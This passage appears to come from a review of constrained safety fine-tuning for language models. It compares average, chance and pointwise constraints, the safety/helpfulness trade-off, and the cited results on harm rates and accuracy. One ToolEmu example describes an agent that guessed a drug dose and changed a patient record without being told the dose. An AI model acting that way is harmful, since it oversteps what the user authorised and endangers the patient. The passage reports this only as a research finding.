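The last two need the least computation, but neither adjusts itself to meet a numerical limit, so the developer picks a setting and finds out afterwards how harmful the model is. *Every Sample Counts* reports SafeDPO runs on Llama 7B, a model from 2023, with offsets of 2, 5 and 10. A classifier rated 40.6%, 32.6% and 78.6% of the responses harmless, respectively. The paper also gives averages of 45% (± 20) for an offset of 5 and 47% (± 30) for an offset of 10, so results at a single setting varied widely. SafeDPO is a rival to the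 paper's own method, and SafeDPO's developers might have tuned it better, but someone using it would evidently have to train several models and choose among them.

### What an average limit lets through

Safe RLHF limits the average cost, so a model can meet the limit and still fail on some prompts. Suppose training makes the responses to some prompts worse and improves none. If the mean degradation is at most ε, responses to up to a fraction ε/τ of the prompts can still degrade by τ or more. For example, if the mean is 0.1, responses to 5% of the prompts can degrade by 2 each.

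Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use this argument against average limits. They measure degradation by taking a safe answer to a harmful prompt and calculating how much less likely the fine-tuned model is to give it than a reference model:

degradation = log(reference probability) − log(new probability)

A value of 2.3 means that the safe answer has become ten times less likely. The value is negative when the safe answer has become more likely, which makes an average limit even weaker than the ε/τ argument implies. If the value is −0.5 on 90% of prompts and 4.5 on the other 10%, the mean is zero, even though the safe answer has become 90 times less likely on that 10%.

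### Limiting the share of badly degraded prompts

Entesari and Fazlyab use what they call a chance constraint, which limits the share of prompts that degrade badly. In their main experiments, they allow at most 5% of the safety examples to degrade by more than 0.1.

Training needs a slope to follow, and a count of failures has none. They therefore replace the count with a ramp:

max(0, 1 + 10 × (degradation − 0.1))

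The ramp is above 1 whenever the degradation is above 0.1, so if its average is at most 0.05, no more than 5% of the examples can be over the threshold. At these settings, the formula simplifies to ten times the degradation, or zero for examples that improved. In practice, the method therefore also limits the mean degradation, with improvements counted as zero, to 0.005. This is the ε/τ argument in reverse, since 0.005/0.1 is 5%. The limit on the mean is stricter than the limit on the share of examples over the threshold. If every example degraded by 0.01, none would reach 0.1, but the mean would be twice the permitted value.

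The method calculates the constraint's penalty weight afresh at every step instead of adjusting the previous one. It checks whether the ordinary training step would break the constraint and, if so, makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The constraint is guaranteed to hold only if the calculation uses exact values. In practice, these are estimated from ten safety examples per step, so violations can still happen. Each step takes about twice as long as in ordinary fine-tuning (282 milliseconds versus 137).

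They tested three chat models. They trained each on 5,000 safe answers to make the reference model, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half from the task and half harmful requests with harmful answers. A classifier judged the responses to 700 new harmful prompts. The table shows the harm rate and then the accuracy for school mathematics. The figures for the two fine-tuned versions are averages over three seeds.

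| Model | Original | Reference | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chance-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 43.0% / 28.0% | 35.0% / 17.0% | 63.7% / 63.3% | 36.0% / 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 43.4% / 38.0% | 54.6% / 25.0% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 54.8% / 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% / 18.5% | 78.6% / 17.5% | 89.4% / 35.5% | 79.4% / 26.8% |

The constraint kept the harm rate within about a percentage point of the reference model's, and accuracy rose above the reference's in all three cases. On two easier tasks, classifying film reviews and news stories, the harm rates were slightly below the reference's and accuracy was between 90% and 99%. On the film reviews, raising the harmful share of the training data from 5% to 50% increased the smaller Qwen model's harm rate only from 31.1% to 34.0%, while under ordinary fine-tuning it rose from 42.5% to 54.6%.

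But the reference models were poor. Training on the 5,000 safe answers had made two of the three more harmful than the original models. The original Qwen 9B model was safer and better at mathematics than the constrained one. A developer who kept the original as a candidate would have noticed this.

Her choice would also depend on the limit. With SafeGrad, another defence in the comparison, the smaller Qwen model had a mathematics accuracy of 54.2% and a harm rate of 49.5%. Entesari and Fazlyab reasonably say that their method is the most accurate of those that keep harm at the reference level. None of these models would meet a 2% limit.

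### A limit for every prompt

*Every Sample Counts* describes a stricter approach, pointwise constraints, in which each training prompt has its own limit. The probability of a standard refusal must be above one threshold for every unsafe prompt and below another for every safe prompt. Within these limits, training keeps the model's answers to ordinary instructions as close as possible to those of a helpful but unsafe starting model.

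Each prompt also has its own multiplier. Suppose one prompt meets its limit with 0.3 to spare and another misses by 0.3. The average excess is zero, so a single shared multiplier would not change. With separate multipliers, only the second prompt's multiplier rises. The method uses an augmented Lagrangian. In a test on a search-ranking task, the extra multipliers added no noticeable training time.

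Some limits may be impossible to meet, for example because a prompt is mislabelled. A relaxed version lets any prompt exceed its limit, but adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. The developer sets the penalty's weight.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 7B on about 12,000 unsafe prompts about violence, financial crime and privacy, together with 1,000 ordinary instructions. They measured refusals on held-out prompts from the same three categories by looking for set phrases at the start of each response. They used a classifier to rate harm in responses to a different set of prompts, and GPT-5.1 to rate helpfulness by comparing answers with the starting model's.

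| Training | Win rate against the starting model | Unsafe prompts refused | Responses rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| Average limit, loose | 49.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Average limit, medium | 44.2% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Average limit, tight | 41.2% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Pointwise limits | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Relaxed, high cost | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
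| Relaxed, low cost | 49.9% | 21.0% | 45.8% |

Pointwise limits gave almost the same safety as the tight average limit and a win rate 3.8 points higher. As intended, they also reduced the worst violations, with an average violation of 0.09 among the worst 5% of held-out examples, compared with 0.31 for an average limit. The paper reports that 96% (± 2) of responses were harmless with pointwise limits and 78% (± 30) with the tight average limit, so pointwise limits also seem more consistent. The 78% figure is far from the 96.4% in the table, so the gap between any two rows is uncertain.

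A developer still has to choose among the models in the table. If she allows at most 5% harmful responses, only the models trained with the tight average limit and the pointwise limits qualify, and she would choose the pointwise model because it is more helpful. If she allows 2%, she can't release any of them. The model trained with the loose average limit is also on the Pareto front for win rate and harmlessness, so the newer method is not the best choice at every level of safety.

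### The limit in training is not the limit on harm

A developer who wants to limit the share of harmful responses can meet the limit set in training exactly and still release a model that is too harmful. This is because these methods limit something easier to train on, such as a cost model's score or the probability of a particular answer, and they measure it on training data.

Entesari and Fazlyab repeated their tests with safer reference models, made with Antibody, a different alignment method. If the constraint preserved safety, the fine-tuned models should have stayed near the reference models' lower harm rates.

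| Model | Safer reference | After film reviews | After news stories | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 20.4% | 37.8% | 35.7% | 34.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 22.4% | 44.4% | 36.4% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.6% | 63.5% | 64.1% | 54.3% |

In every case, the harm rate rose by more than 11 percentage points. Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that the probabilities of the safe answers do not fully capture the extra safety of the new references. They add that they kept the settings they had tuned for the earlier references, and that a safer reference probably needs a tighter threshold. The developer would find the right threshold by training at several values and measuring each model's harm rate, which is a hyperparameter search. The results list harm rates and accuracy but not the share of examples over the threshold, so the models may also have violated the constraint itself.

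Small changes in a training limit can greatly change how often a model refuses unsafe prompts. In *Every Sample Counts*, the loose, medium and tight average limits correspond to a typical probability of about 73%, 76% and 79% for each token of the standard refusal. The models trained under these limits refused 39.7%, 70.0% and 100.0% of the unsafe prompts, respectively. Some of this difference may be variation between runs, but a developer could hardly have predicted from the three limits which model would refuse enough.

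Meeting the limits in training also doesn't guarantee that they hold on new prompts. When the same researchers first tried a different safety dataset, pointwise limits changed the model's behaviour on the training prompts but barely changed it on the test prompts. They discovered this by checking held-out data, as any developer would have to, and then built a new training set using only examples on which all the human labellers agreed.

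The evidence is least certain on whether training prevents over-refusal. The pointwise method limits the probability that the model answers each safe prompt with one standard refusal, but the model can decline in many other words. The paper reports no over-refusal rate, though needless refusals would probably lower the win rate. Entesari and Fazlyab neither limit over-refusal nor measure it.

Training with limits also adds settings. The chance-constrained method needs a degradation threshold, a permitted share, the steepness of the ramp and the strength of the correction. The pointwise method needs two probability thresholds, a step size for the multipliers and the weight of the squared penalty. Some of these have little effect. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied three of their settings one at a time on the film reviews, the harm rate stayed between 30% and 35%.

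Accuracy still depends on the training seed. Across three seeds, the constrained Qwen 4B model's mathematics accuracy averaged 26.7%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. Even if all three runs met the limits, a developer would gain a lot of accuracy by choosing the best one.

### Does training move the trade-off?

Training with limits would be most valuable if it produced models that were more helpful, at the same level of harm, than any ordinary training can produce. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it does. The study tests ordinary DPO, without any constraint, on agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

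The 144 tasks come from the ToolEmu benchmark and are mostly legitimate requests that an agent could handle dangerously. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the new dose. Before safety training, a Qwen model guessed 1,500 milligrams twice a day and updated the record. Afterward, it asked for the dose.

Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion weights in five ways: for safety only, for helpfulness only, for safety and then helpfulness, for helpfulness and then safety, and for both at once. Plaut used two training strengths and three seeds for each, and held out half of the tasks for testing. Language models scored safety and helpfulness separately from 0 to 3, and the judge used for testing was always different from the one that had labelled the training data.

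The changes in the two scores fell close to a single downward line, which accounts for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training for both goals at once produced another point on the same line. When helpfulness training came second, 84% of the safety gain survived, but only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived when safety training came second. SACPO can also train for helpfulness first and safety second, although it deals with chat responses and controls the strength of its second stage.

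The line doesn't hold for every model. GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, while Phi 4, one of the four starting models, scored 2.69 and 1.74. The training data even included GPT-5.1's attempts at the tasks. Plaut acknowledges that training for both goals may have failed because it had far fewer usable pairs than the other versions. The study used one benchmark and one training method, so it doesn't rule out that a constrained method would do better.

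Other work reports gains in both safety and helpfulness. Three of four models merged with SafeMERGE were safer than the original chat models and better at mathematics. Entesari and Fazlyab's models learned some mathematics while staying as safe as their reference models. These findings are compatible with Plaut's because the studies measure helpfulness differently. A model can learn to solve equations without answering more harmful requests. In ToolEmu, by contrast, the same action often raises the helpfulness score and lowers the safety score, and an agent that stops to ask a question typically gets 2 for helpfulness instead of 3.

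At nearly the same refusal rate, pointwise limits reduced helpfulness less than the tight average limit did, which is an improvement if it holds across runs. But every model that refused more than the starting model was also less helpful. Changing the training method may give a developer better options, but she will probably still have to give up some helpfulness for safety when the two measures cover the same kind of request.

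Whether constrained training is worth the extra training time depends on how many more feasible candidates it produces. Suppose a developer has time for ten ordinary runs or five constrained runs that each take twice as long. If 5% of ordinary runs and 30% of constrained runs are feasible, constrained training raises her chance of getting at least one feasible model from 40% to 83%. If the constraint doesn't change the measured rates, only 5% of constrained runs are feasible and her chance falls to 23%. A few trial runs of each kind, tested on the same held-out prompts, would help her decide.
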